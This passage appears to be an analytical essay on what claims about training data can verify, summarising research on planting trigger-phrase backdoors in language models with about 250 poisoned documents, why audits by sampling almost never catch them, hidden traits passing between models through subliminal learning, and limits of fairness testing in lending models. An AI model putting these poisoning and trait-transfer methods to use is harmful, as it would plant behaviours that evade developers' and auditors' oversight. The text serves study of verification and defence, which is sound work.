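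A verifier can learn very little about rare records from a claim about a share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100.

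The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of planted examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

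Suppose a developer attests that 60% of a corpus of 100 million documents is in English, within one percentage point. That tolerance covers a million documents, 4,000 times the 250. An exact count wouldn't help either, because 250 documents change a share by at most 0.00025 percentage points.

A random sample isn't much better. The 18,445 documents that give a margin of one percentage point have about a 4.5% chance of including any of the 250:

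1 − (1 − 18,445 / 100,000,000)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045

An auditor would have to open about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance of seeing a planted one, and would then have to recognise it on sight.

The developer may not know about the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues consider attackers who plant text on the public web and wait for developers to collect it, so the developer may be honest and every statement in its attestation may be true. The developer could attest that it filtered the whole corpus, but the filter would have to recognise an attack that nobody had described yet. Records of each document's source could at least narrow down who was able to plant the text. A commitment to the corpus would also help after an incident, because an investigator who had discovered the trigger could search for it in the same text that the developer trained on.

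It is less clear how often a planted behaviour survives the rest of a model's training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They didn't test realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on it as inconclusive. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites several studies as evidence that such behaviours can survive. Its own experiments instead measure the loss of quality on ordinary text, which does depend on the share of corrupted data.

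*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, weakened the effect of planted comments. When the comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens, they raised a 65-million-parameter model's preference for one name over another by 18.6 percentage points. After instruction tuning, the increase was 7.4 points, or about 40% of the original effect. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained. But these models are small, and a mild preference may wear off more easily than a response to a trigger.

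### Traits that the text doesn't show

Planted documents at least contain something a reader could find. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a language model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a teacher model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes names the cat when asked about its favourite animal, although the training data never mention cats.

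Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from independently initialised models. Their theoretical explanation is that if two models start with the same weights, training one on the other's output moves it, under suitable conditions, in the direction the other has already moved. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that a shared starting point is required, and adds that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the effect.

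Tests with different teacher and student models at first supported this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen models on numbers from OLMo teachers, and OLMo models on numbers from Qwen teachers, and found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers. A Qwen student of an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before training.

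*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) disputes the condition. It reports transfer between models that don't share starting weights, data order or a training corpus, and even between models of different sizes and architectures. It also found the effect without low-rank adaptation (LoRA), contrary to the title of another paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Its experiments used base models, which have had no chat training, and this may explain part of the disagreement. If the result holds up, a shared starting point makes transfer easier but isn't necessary, so a verifier shouldn't rely on a different base model to prevent it.

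The trait can change as it passes between models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found strong transfer between similar ones, so a test for one exact trait could miss a related one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) says other researchers have shown that backdoors and capabilities can pass between models in the same way. It also describes earlier work that traced most of the effect to a few positions in the text, where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens.

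These results limit what a developer can prove by describing its data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on a million number puzzles written by another model. It can truthfully attest that all the data are puzzles, that half are easy, and that none mentions an animal or a person. The chat model could still have picked up a trait from the model that wrote the puzzles.

The company would have to attest to how it produced the data as well as what they contain. A hash of the teacher model isn't enough, because in the original experiment the trait came from an instruction and the teacher's weights were the same with or without it. The attestation therefore has to cover the teacher's instructions, and somebody has to test how the teacher behaves under them. A verifier with access to the student may instead be able to use the method in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, which identifies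 acquired traits from the change in the student's weights, without access to the training data.

### From balanced data to fair decisions

Duddu and colleagues call an equitable distribution of the training data "a prerequisite for fairness". They argue that biased datasets tend to produce less fair models than unbiased ones, citing only Kamiran and Calders (2011). They don't claim that balanced data are sufficient. They write that fairness requires a separate test of the model's predictions, and the result depends heavily on the reference data chosen for the test.

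The experiments by Ganesh and colleagues partly support them. Predictions were less certain for underrepresented groups, so changing the order of the data affected those groups more. If the lender's file contained few women, its decisions about women would probably vary more from one training run to the next. A larger share of women should make those decisions more stable.

But a lender could still train a reasonably fair model on an unbalanced file, or an unfair one on a balanced file. Ganesh and colleagues made a model fairer in a single pass by changing only the order of the data, and the results were competitive with established methods for reducing bias. They also tested reweighing, which gives some records more weight than others. An attested share of 45 to 55% women is therefore some evidence that the lender has avoided one common cause of unfairness.

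Training data with the right share of women can also be unrepresentative, even if the lender didn't pick the records to mislead anyone. If the lender used to approve women only when they had unusually high incomes, the model may make poor predictions for most of the women who apply.

Even perfect predictions can fail a fairness test. Suppose 10% of female applicants and 20% of male applicants would default, and the model refuses exactly those people. The model is fair by average odds because it makes no errors in either group, but it fails demographic parity, which compares approval rates, by 10 percentage points. The supervisor has to decide which measure matters, and that decision can't be derived from facts about the training data.

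Testing a model's predictions is less reliable for safety than for fairness. A supervisor can estimate average error rates for men and women from a few thousand cases, but those cases will almost certainly not include the secret trigger for a backdoor. Good results on ordinary inputs therefore can't show that a model has no backdoor, and neither can a balanced training file.

A fairness result also applies only to the model that the supervisor tested. If the lender retrains on the same attested file in a new random order, the claim about the data remains true, but the gap between men and women may change. The supervisor would need to test the new model before the lender uses it for any decisions.
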